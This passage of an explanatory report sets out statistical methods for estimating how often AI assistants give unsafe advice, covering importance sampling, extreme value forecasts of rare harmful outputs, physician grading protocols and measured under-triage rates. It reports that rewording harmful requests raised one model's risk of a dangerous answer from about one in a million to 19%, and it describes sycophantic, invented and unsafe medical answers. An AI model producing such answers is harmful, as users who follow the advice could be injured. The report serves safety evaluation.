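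They came closest to ordinary advice when they asked two of the models two sets of 20 harmless questions. One set tested for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the other for invented facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the fault was rarest. However, the researchers chose leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of the nonexistent Pacific tree octopus, because typical harmless questions produce these faults too rarely to test the method.

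Applying this method to questions about medicines or fuse boxes would raise further difficulties. Calculating the likelihood ratio requires the model's internal probabilities, so outsiders can't do it for most commercial assistants. The altered version also has to make the same mistakes as the original, only more often. That is easier to achieve for harmful requests, where the main safeguard is a general tendency to refuse, than for advice, where an error about ladders and an error about mushrooms may have nothing in common. False flags would still inflate the result, because the method estimates how often the grader would flag the original's answers.

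Even a perfect estimate applies to only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. The risk of a dangerous answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had a risk of about 1 in a million, while its worst rewording had a risk of 19%. The 19% comes from the most extreme of 25 versions, so it overstates the typical shift, but it shows why one test question can't represent all the ways people might ask for the same thing.

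### From tested questions to untested ones

A company might estimate the risk of a few thousand questions, while its users ask millions of others. *Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that predicts events more extreme than any on record, such as floods, from the largest ones observed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied it to per-question risk:

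1. They estimate the risk *p* of each test question and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with the risk.
2. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high.
3. They extend the line to rarer, riskier questions than any in the test.

For example, suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 questions each have a risk of at least 10⁻⁶ (1 in a million), and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 each have a risk of at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, it shrinks by a third of its current size with each further factor of ten.

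| Riskiest questions | Risk of at least | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 15 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested this method mainly on Anthropic's Claude models, using machine-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all their settings, they came that close 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the first method.

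To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful reply. They used the estimates for 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to predict the highest risks in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both parts, which makes this an easier test than predicting the risks from new questions.

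These forecasts are designed for dangers where a single occurrence is a disaster. With billions of health answers a week, some are almost certainly unsafe, and estimating injuries requires knowing how many. It is more useful to forecast the share of questions whose chance of getting an unsafe answer exceeds some threshold, such as one in two, because those questions will produce unsafe answers repeatedly. This forecast still depends on the test questions coming from the same mix as real ones. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test questions to 2 billion answers requires more than six.

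Extending the line also works only if some answers in the test show a milder form of the failure that worse questions would produce. If an assistant is always right about some mushrooms and always wrong about others, a test that happens to include only the first group won't reveal its errors on the second.

An earlier approach suits such fixed errors better. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied tiny models that always give the same output for the same input, so only the input was random. They estimated how often random text would make a model produce a particular next word or word fragment, for outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model and checked the results against about 4.3 billion runs. Importance sampling, this time over inputs, beat extrapolating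 from the model's internal activity, and both beat ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton knew the probability of every input because they generated their text from exact formulas, and nobody has such a formula for the questions people ask an assistant.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found serious faults in these estimators on the same tiny models. Importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest outputs and returned zero, which a company could mistake for proof of safety. The best earlier method based on internal activity tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method was more accurate in most comparisons when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but the earlier activity-based method did better when underestimates were penalized heavily. A team deciding whether to release a model might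 reasonably prefer an overestimate, but the same bias would inflate an estimate of injuries.

### Whether the same mistake comes back

The usefulness of repeated sampling for ordinary advice depends on whether mistakes recur, and the medical evidence is mixed. In *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models each answered 54 difficult emergency cases three times. Two emergency physicians rated 44 of the 972 replies as dangerous. These came from 34 combinations of case and model. The model gave a dangerous reply once or twice in 31 of those combinations, and all three times in only three.

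That is still far more repetition than chance would produce. If every combination had the same 4.5% risk, the expected number with three dangerous replies would have been about 0.03. The counts imply that when one reply was dangerous, another from the same model on the same case was dangerous about 30% of the time. The true figure may be higher, because the physicians' agreement was only moderate, and they might have rated a borderline reply dangerous in one run but not in the next.

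Grading is unlikely to explain all the variation, though. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), researchers ran an AI system for checking patients' medicines ten times per patient. Its results were highly consistent for only 27 of 190 patients, and they varied five times as much as the AI grader's own scoring. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, models asked again about 107 cancer cases departed from their first treatment recommendation 13% to 30% of the time. In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025), the expected lowest score among ten answers to a case was a third below that of a single answer for the best model and two-thirds below for the least stable ones.

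These were mostly clinicians' tasks. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) tested advice to the public by giving GPT-4o mini six urgent scenarios in Japanese, including a sudden severe headache and a swollen face with throat discomfort. In every setting, at least 99.7% of replies were *under-triage*, meaning that they treated the condition as less urgent than it was. With the randomness turned up, the most common action accounted for less than half of the replies to a typical case, but the alternatives were nearly always too mild as well. This was a small, older model, and its instructions told it to behave as a layperson, so it may have been imitating what people do instead of advising them.

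Consistency scores can't show whether a model's answers are safe, because a model can be consistently wrong. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 patients' questions about breathing problems to three newer assistants twice, several days apart. ChatGPT-5.5 made major safety errors on five questions in the first round, and nine of its 150 pairs of answers differed in a clinically important way. Based on these figures, anywhere from none to all five of the errors could have recurred in the second round.

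There is less evidence on practical advice outside medicine. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) put 270 real questions about computer security to five models, ten times each, and 90% to 97% of the questions got broadly consistent answers. But two highly rated answers from one model contradicted each other about what a secure web connection guarantees. That contradiction causes no physical injury, but a similar one about whether an electrical circuit is off could kill someone.

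The cause of an error probably affects whether it recurs. A refusal can fail at random, but a fact the model has learnt wrongly is likely to come out wrong each time. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option under all five wordings of a medical exam question in 77 cases out of 200. Rewording had a far larger effect on the harmful requests. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied science and trivia questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 extra tries. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between tries, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. A second model often exposes repeated errors. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B got consistently wrong.

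Reasoning before replying may make a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two otherwise unchanged models. With it on, the models made fewer errors on exam-style problems, but in all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match. If that holds for advice, asking the same question again will reveal less as assistants improve.

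For measuring prevalence, graders learn more from answers to new questions than from repeated answers to the same one. Repeated answers are correlated, much like answers from one conversation. The three runs by Liu and colleagues imply a correlation of about 0.26, so ten answers to one question give about as much information as three answers to separate questions. Repeats make sense when each question takes a lot of work to prepare, as when a panel of doctors must first agree on what a good answer contains.

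They also help to diagnose a fault once graders have found it. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, which covers advice for parents of children with a bleeding disorder, recommends asking high-risk questions at least three to five times to separate a lasting tendency from a one-off failure. Asking five times would catch a failure that occurs in 30% of answers about 83% of the time, but one that occurs in 1 in 1,000 answers only 0.5% of the time. Importance sampling could help with the rarer failure if someone already suspects that the question can produce it.

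## How experts grade an answer for danger

The calculations so far have treated an expert's label of "safe" or "unsafe" as the truth, but two doctors could easily label the same answer differently. For example, the bromide patient's doctors got a reply from ChatGPT that named bromide as a replacement for chloride without a health warning. One doctor might mark it safe, as a fair reply to a vague question about chemistry, while another might mark it unsafe because people eat chloride and could eat bromide in its place.

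A grading protocol specifies in advance who grades, what they see, what they judge, how many of them judge each answer and what happens when they disagree. Graders can judge the text, by asking whether a dose is wrong, or the likely result, by asking what that dose would do to a child. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) chose a question between these two. They thought harm was too hard to assess without a patient's full history, so they asked 12 clinicians whether an error would change the diagnosis or the treatment.

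### Scales of harm

The usual scale for results comes from hospital safety work. WHO's *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009) sorts what happened to a patient by the type of harm and its degree. Cooper, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care*, set out the five degrees:

| Level | What happened to the patient |
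|---|---|
| None | No symptoms and no treatment |
| Mild | Mild symptoms or brief loss of function, with minor treatment or extra observation at most |
| Moderate | Further treatment or surgery, a longer hospital stay, or lasting harm |
| Severe | Life-saving or other major treatment, a shortened life, or major lasting harm |
| Death | The incident probably caused the death or brought it forward |

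Some injuries could fit more than one level. The man with bromism spent three weeks in hospital and recovered. That looks like moderate harm on the WHO scale, though a grader could call his treatment a major intervention and rate the harm as severe. Cooper and colleagues found 21 systems for grading harm in primary care, and the 12 that used hospital admission as a marker assigned it to different levels. Their own system counts a short admission as moderate harm and a prolonged one as severe, so his would be severe. They also added a category for errors caught in time, such as a wrong prescription noticed by a pharmacist, and one for reports with too little detail to grade. Most chat logs would belong in the last category, because they end before the person does anything.

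Graders of chat logs have to imagine someone who follows the advice. They should rate how bad the injury would be if it happened, and record separately how likely it is. If a grader marks a bad tip about mushrooms as "mild" because few people would fall ill, then multiplying that rating by the chance of injury counts the chance twice.

The RAND/UCLA appropriateness scale rates actions instead of results. Experts score each possible action from 1 to 9 according to whether its expected benefit outweighs its expected harm. A score of 7 or more means an adviser should recommend the action, 3 or less means an adviser should not, and 4 to 6 is uncertain. Because experts rate good actions as well as bad ones, they can grade errors of omission as easily as errors of commission. The scale's drawback for estimating injuries is that expected harm combines severity and likelihood in one number.

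### The NOHARM protocol

The fullest published protocol combines the two scales. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test of medical advice whose current version covers models they tested up to June 2026. They worked in four steps:

1. They took 4,356 questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care, and selected 100 from ten specialties. They altered details so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then chose ten variations of each case that should not change the right advice, which made 1,100 tasks in all.
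2. They asked eight AI models for both good and bad recommendations in each case, and merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 distinct actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a certain antibiotic.
3. Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action from 1 to 9 without seeing each other's ratings. That produced 12,747 ratings.
4. An AI grader compares an assistant's answer with the rated list. If the answer leaves out an action that scored 7 or more, it makes an error of omission. If it recommends one that scored 3 or less, it makes an error of commission.

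An error's severity depends on how far the action's rating is from the middle of the scale. Recommending an action rated 1 or leaving out one rated 9 is potentially severe. The same errors are moderate for ratings of 2 and 8, and mild for 3 and 7. Death has no separate severity level, so the results can't show how many of the severe errors might be fatal.

The physicians rate actions and never see an assistant's answer, so they can't be swayed by a company's name or confident prose. Other study designs leave raters more open to influence. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of invented titles in AI recommendations, showed labellers the AI grader's verdict on the labelling form, and its authors acknowledge that this biases the labels towards that verdict.

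Wu and colleagues settle disagreements by rule instead of discussion. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so, and otherwise it drops to the level below. They chose this strict rule because judgements of severe harm are noisy, but it also lowers the measured rate of severe errors. If each physician recognised a truly severe error 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three would do so only 51% of the time. A majority vote would catch 90%, but it would also label more errors as severe when they aren't.

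Physicians counted as agreeing if their three scores fell within a three-point range, which happened on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. Scores of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as agreement, even though one physician thinks that leaving out the action risks mild harm and another thinks the harm could be severe. By a stricter measure, 84% of ratings were identical or nearly so.

### What the NOHARM tests found

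Wu and colleagues mainly compared 20 general AI models and four clinical tools, which search medical literature before answering. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

They also scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing, which risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Every AI model they tested did better. The comparison shows that recommending nothing can injure people too, but a doctor who writes to a specialist usually plans to do something even if the AI is unavailable.

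Some of the 80% omission figure may reflect short answers more than ignorance. The AI grader often marked actions as missing when the answer only implied them, many of the omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, and general models did better when the researchers asked them to be complete. But the scores can also understate danger. They cover only recommendations that match something on the list, and an answer that names the right medicine at a different dose can earn half credit, though a tenfold overdose should earn none in an estimate of injuries.

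All these cases are questions that doctors found hard enough to ask a specialist, and they come with test results and medical histories. A parent asking about a fever usually has an easier problem but leaves out more of the facts. A doctor may also supply a missing warning that a parent would not know to look for. The rate for the public could therefore be higher or lower. Wu and colleagues also warn against reading their figures as rates of real events.

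They then tested the cases on 101 practising US physicians in a randomised study. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. All 606 plans were scored against the same graders' list. Physicians did better in both conditions that allowed AI, but their plans still scored below those of the leading models working alone. Physicians who used the AI exchanged an average of only 1.8 rounds of messages with it per case, and they often left out its good recommendations. If they had adopted everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the assistant's. What a reader does with an answer can therefore score quite differently from the answer itself, even when the reader is a doctor.

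### Written criteria and the errors nobody foresaw

OpenAI's test set, HealthBench, contains 5,000 conversations developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Hisada, Orimo and colleagues explain the scoring in *JHealthBench-L* (2026). Physicians write criteria for each conversation and give each criterion points, positive for something a good reply should contain and negative for an error or a danger. An AI grader decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the reply's total points divided by the most it could earn.

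A HealthBench score combines points earned for good content with penalties for harmful content, so it doesn't show how often answers are unsafe. Suppose a reply can earn 40 points and loses 10 if it recommends a dangerous dose. A reply that earns 36 points but recommends the dose scores 65%, the same as one that earns 26 points and recommends nothing harmful. Estimating injuries would require separate results for the negative criteria, with the severity of each.

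A more basic objection is that criteria catch only the errors their writers foresaw. To test this, Farrow and colleagues took AI replies to HealthBench questions, had another model insert a single mistake of a known type without reference to the criteria, and scored both versions. In the example they illustrate, a hundredfold dosing error leaves the score essentially unchanged.

On all three medical benchmarks, the original answer and the damaged version most often tied. If a tie counts as half a win, chance gives the original a win rate of 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. HealthBench did best, at 0.599. The original won a majority of pairs for only three of the 13 types of error. The clinicians had agreed that wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds could change a patient's treatment, yet these were among the errors the criteria were worst at detecting.

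These errors were artificial, and nobody had checked the original replies for mistakes, so the figures don't measure the share of natural errors that HealthBench misses. Still, they make it hard to treat a good score as evidence that dangerous errors are rare. A physician writing a criterion about treating a headache can list the right dose but not every wrong number a model might produce.

Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they added criteria that named each type of error. The grader then caught 61.8% of the treatment errors and 86.4% of the needless referrals to urgent care, but it also rejected real studies, especially recent ones, as invented. Second, they had an AI system search for evidence on each claim in 380 pairs where the scores had tied. It caught the planted error about 78% of the time, but it also found an unsupported claim in 55.3% of the original replies. Some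 of those claims may have been real mistakes, but a grader that flags half of all replies would be of little use in searching for one reply in 10,000.

Criteria can also be wrong. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan, and more than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original HealthBench material. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. In another case, stopping a medicine earned 7 points under one criterion and lost 10 under a second. Other criteria were right only in the country they were written for. In a Brazilian case about chest pain, a criterion required Brazil's emergency numbers. None of 54 AI replies to the Japanese translation met it, but 48 met the localised version, which required Japan's 119.

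### How often doctors agree

Even when the criteria are good, the physicians who grade HealthBench replies don't always apply them in the same way. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements of whether a reply met a criterion. These covered 29,511 cases, each judged by two to five physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of them. In the Japanese study by Hisada and colleagues, pairs of doctors agreed on 75.6% of 911 shared judgements. The table also includes the clinicians who rated mental health replies for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

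| Study | What the clinicians judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether a reply met a HealthBench criterion | 77.5% |
| Hisada and colleagues | Whether a reply met a Japanese version of a criterion | 75.6% |
| Farrow and colleagues | Whether a planted error would change diagnosis or treatment | 69.2% |
| OpenAI | Whether a reply about mental health was desirable | 71–77% |

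Some of this agreement is due to chance. In the HealthBench data, 77% of all judgements were "met", so two physicians who marked at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The Japanese doctors' kappa was 0.51, which is usually considered moderate.

Removing the harshest and most lenient graders would hardly reduce disagreement, because Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the other 81.8% depended on the particular case. Physicians disagreed more than average about emergency referrals (25.8%), where a mistake could matter most. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while real medical uncertainty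 had no measurable effect. Giving graders more of the conversation might therefore help, although missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

When unsafe answers are rare, percent agreement and kappa are both hard to interpret. If two doctors each flag five answers in 10,000, with none in common, they agree on 99.9% of the answers but never on a dangerous one. Kappa would be about zero, which is fair here, but it can mislead in other cases. When Hisada and colleagues' reviewers checked the criteria themselves, they agreed 93.7% of the time, almost always that nothing was wrong, and kappa was still near zero. A study of rare dangers should therefore report how often a second grader confirms what the first one flagged.

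AI graders agree with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other. For HealthBench, *MeditronFO* (2026) reports an agreement score (F1, where 1 is perfect) of 0.698 for an open model and 0.672 for physicians, each measured against other physicians' labels. In the Japanese study, all nine AI graders scored higher than the doctors did against each other. That comparison favours the AI graders because their labels were checked against a set in which reviewers had already resolved the doctors' disagreements.

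Scores still depend on which AI model does the grading. The *MeditronFO* grader gave one model 6.9 points more on HealthBench than OpenAI had reported, and 11.6 points more on HealthBench's hardest questions. The Japanese study's main grader changed its verdict 7.3% of the time when it marked the same reply against the same criterion again. This inconsistency hardly affects an average over thousands of criteria, but it is far too large for counting events that happen once in 10,000 answers.

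### False flags when danger is rare

Suppose 1 answer in 10,000 is unsafe. An AI grader flags 90% of the unsafe answers (its *sensitivity*) and passes 99.9% of the safe ones (its *specificity*). This would be an excellent grader by the standards above. In a million answers, it produces these results:

| | Unsafe answers | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,900 |

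Only 90 of the 1,090 flagged answers, or about 8%, are unsafe. A company that reported the flagged share as the prevalence of unsafe answers would overstate it elevenfold. It could also miss progress, because if a new version of the assistant gave 65% fewer unsafe answers, the number of flags would fall by only about 5%.

Experts can remove the false flags by reading every flagged answer, which takes about 12 readings for each real case. They can't recover the ten unsafe answers that the grader missed unless they also read unflagged ones. Some AI graders miss far more than one in ten. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies agents that carry out transactions for customers, describes a grader with a sensitivity of about 20%. The grader flagged nothing in one set of conversations that did contain faults, and no correction can recover the fault rate when there are no flags.

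The experts' grades need the same scrutiny, because a doctor who wrongly fails 1 safe answer in 1,000 inflates the count of unsafe answers as much as the AI does. Having colleagues reread the failed answers takes little time because there are few of them. If three doctors each wrongly failed 1 safe answer in 100, independently of one another, all three would fail the same safe answer only once in a million. But if each caught 90% of the unsafe answers, all three would agree on only 73% of them. Their errors also wouldn't be fully independent, since an answer that misleads one doctor is more likely to mislead the next.

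### Correcting the count

If the grader's error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true prevalence. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests, is

*prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

In the example, the flagged share is 0.00109. The numerator is 0.00109 + 0.999 − 1, or 0.00009, and the denominator is 0.899. Dividing gives 0.0001, the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to AI graders and adds confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in the two error rates.

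The correction is difficult because the specificity is uncertain. Suppose the company believes the specificity is 99.9%, but the true figure is 99.89%. The corrected estimate is then more than double the true prevalence. If the true figure is 99.91%, the estimate is slightly below zero. Negative estimates have occurred even with much more common faults. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of four corrected rates for a film catalogue were negative because the specificity was estimated from three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a specificity of 96.8% from 94 examples, and set any corrected rate to zero if the grader had flagged less than 3.2%. With that grader and a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the flagged share would vary around the cut-off, and the company would report zero roughly half the time.

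Dobi and colleagues describe how Pinterest checks its AI labels against a "gold set" of trusted ones. A set of a few thousand is enough to expose a poor grader. But even if a grader flagged none of 3,000 safe answers, the rule of three would only show that its false-flag rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, and that limit is still ten times the prevalence in the example.

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids estimating the two error rates separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a way to combine many machine predictions with a small set of trusted data, whatever the quality of the predictions. For unsafe answers, the AI grades a large sample, and experts also grade a small random one:

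*prevalence = AI's flagged share in the large sample − (AI's flagged share − experts' unsafe share) in the small sample*

Suppose the AI flags 3% of the answers in both the large and small samples, but experts flag only 1% of those in the small sample. The estimate is then 1%. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate when the samples are large. They also recommend a tuned version, which gives the AI's labels less weight when they are less informative.

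The savings depend heavily on how common the fault is. If one answer in five were unsafe, the grader in the example would cut the number of expert labels needed by a factor of about eight. The next table applies Chen and colleagues' variance formulas to a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, assuming unlimited AI labels and error-free experts.

| Method | Expert labels for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|
| Experts grade a random sample without AI | 1 million |
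| Rogan-Gladen correction | 12.5 million |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.1 million |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 930,000 |

Two of the corrections are worse than ignoring the AI grader, because the random variation in its false flags outweighs the few real cases. Tuning fixes this by giving the grader a weight of about 0.08, but then it saves only 7% of the work. The problem is that the experts' sample is chosen at random. With two-phase sampling, which favours flagged answers, about 120,000 labels would be enough, provided the experts already had a good idea of how many unsafe answers the grader misses.

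Reusing an AI grader's old error rates for a new model is also risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had an AI grader mark biology answers from two models. The grader's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one model and 1.38 for the other, where 1 is no better than guessing and 2 is perfect. In one subject, assuming the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. A company that wants to know whether its new assistant is safer than the last should therefore have experts check the grader's marks on answers from both.

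### Measuring rare conversations at OpenAI

OpenAI faced this problem with conversations about mental health. Psychiatric harm is outside the scope here, but the method would carry over to doses or ladders. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT's users showed signs of three kinds of distress:

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
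| Suicidal planning or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on the AI | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The lowest figure, 0.01% of messages, is 1 in 10,000, the same prevalence as in the example. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its system has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations, and that for an event this rare even a very accurate test may flag more harmless cases than real ones. It adds that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly. OpenAI doesn't give its detector's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it corrected the figures for false positives, so outsiders can't tell how far 0.01% might be from the true rate.

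These percentages describe what users wrote. To judge the replies, OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians on written guides to good and bad behaviour, then estimated how often replies in difficult conversations fell short. After an update to GPT-5, that rate in production traffic fell by an estimated 65% for psychosis, mania and similar conditions. It makes sense to find the relevant conversations before grading the replies, because bad replies are much more common in that group. False flags therefore distort the estimate less, and experts find more bad replies for the same amount of labelling. A company could do the same with questions about children's medicines, though it would not count any that its search missed.

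OpenAI also tested its models on conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. On more than 1,000 of these about mental health, an automated grader found that the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the earlier version. Clinicians compared the update with the older GPT-4o on 677 difficult replies and found that the update gave 39% fewer undesired ones. OpenAI warns that error rates from such tests don't represent average traffic. To use the 8% failure rate in an estimate of injuries, researchers would also need to know roughly how often people have conversations like these.

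### Electricians, home canners and mountain guides

Medicine has licensed experts who are used to grading one another's decisions. For wiring, the obvious graders are qualified electricians, whom many places license. But electricians may not notice when an answer leaves out a step they take without thinking, such as testing that a wire is dead. They may also fail any answer that doesn't tell the person to hire an electrician. A panel should include someone who has watched amateurs try the job.

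Experience is a poor qualification for grading answers about home canning, and a food microbiologist who has never filled a jar would be a better judge. Improperly canned vegetables can cause botulism, a rare and sometimes fatal poisoning. Someone who has canned green beans the wrong way for 30 years, at 20 jars a year, may never have seen a bad jar. But by the rule of three, 600 safe jars rule out only a risk above about 1 in 200 per jar.

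For canning, a written standard could replace most of the panel. The US Department of Agriculture publishes tested times and pressures for particular foods, with adjustments for jar size and altitude, so a grader can check an answer's numbers against them. Written criteria also work best when they check specific facts like these. In a separate experiment with correct and false medical answers, Farrow and colleagues found that such criteria were twice as likely as others to tell the two apart. Without those criteria, the share of ties on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%. An expert would still need to judge an unlisted recipe, because an untested recipe isn't necessarily dangerous.

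Wiring codes would help less. They mostly describe the finished installation, but an amateur can get a fatal shock while following instructions for a socket that meets the code. Many code violations would also never hurt anyone. Codes differ between countries, too. Black insulation marks the neutral wire in older British houses and a live wire in American ones, so an instruction that is correct for an older British house can be deadly in an American one. The grader therefore has to know where the user is, and an answer that doesn't account for the country when it should contains an error of omission.

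Mountaineering decisions come closest to the judgements the RAND/UCLA scale was made for. Avalanche services publish danger levels, and manufacturers specify the loads ropes can hold, but no standard covers whether two tired people should turn back at noon. Qualified guides could rate a list of actions for each situation, as the NOHARM physicians did. The panel could also include rescuers, who see the parties that guides don't lead, but they mainly see trips that went wrong and may overrate the danger.

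Such a panel should also rate the option of doing nothing. In the Stanford cases, doing nothing risked severe harm more than a third of the time. In everyday situations, leaving a socket alone, throwing out the beans or staying off the mountain is usually harmless, so an answer that advises against going ahead will often get the safest grade. If graders always rewarded such answers, they would give top marks to an assistant that refuses every question about ladders, including how to stop one from slipping.

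## How often medical answers are unsafe

In published tests, the share of unsafe medical answers ranges from zero to more than 60%. This is partly because some assistants are safer than others, and partly because researchers differ in which questions they ask, what form of answer they allow and what they call unsafe.

### Tests of recent models

In July 2026 Xiao and colleagues put 150 questions about breathing problems to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 through their public websites. They took the questions from patient-information sites, online enquiry services and scenarios of their own. Before they collected any answers, a panel of five clinicians set out what a good answer to each question had to contain, which warning signs it had to mention and how soon the person needed care. Two respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which assistant had written them,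 and a third physician settled the important disagreements. They counted a mistake as a major safety error if it could reasonably change what a patient did and raise the risk of serious harm.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major safety error | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Under-triage, all 150 questions | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Under-triage, 50 emergencies | 8% | 16% | 22% |
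| Acceptable answer overall | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |

ChatGPT's 3.3% is five answers out of 150, so its true rate on questions like these could be between about 1% and 8%. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, which may do better.

A third of the questions described emergencies, because Xiao and colleagues wanted 50 questions at each of three levels of risk. They call the set a stress test and say that it doesn't represent what patients usually ask. The mix makes a large difference. ChatGPT under-triaged four of the 50 emergencies and three of the other 100 questions. Suppose those three were all of moderate risk, and that in real traffic 1% of questions about breathing are emergencies, 9% carry a moderate risk and 90% a low one. The expected rate of under-triage is then

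*0.01 × 8% + 0.09 × 6% + 0.90 × 0% = 0.62%*

The assistant is no safer than before, but the rate has fallen from 4.7% to 0.6%.

Tests on narrower subjects, published in August and September 2026, mostly found higher rates. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* found that 28 of 300 answers about nerve pain from diabetes (9.3%) were unsafe or potentially unsafe, though the researchers classed only six as major. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* found that 16 of 150 answers about mouth ulcers (10.7%) were potentially unsafe, five of them in a minor way.

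The highest figures come from dentistry. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* reports safety concerns in 15% of ChatGPT's answers and 62.5% of Gemini's. Most of Gemini's 25 problem answers recommended clear aligners too firmly, and 15 did not refer people for an examination they needed. Someone who chooses the wrong brace may need the work redone, which is far less serious than a missed case of respiratory failure. Dental advice can therefore be unsafe much more often than advice about breathing and still injure fewer people.

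### Missed emergencies

The best-known figure in this field is that ChatGPT Health under-triages 52% of emergencies. OpenAI launched this ChatGPT feature on January 7, 2026, and Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it within days in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 invented cases from 21 areas of medicine. Each case had one version with symptoms alone and another that added findings such as blood tests, making 60 vignettes in total.

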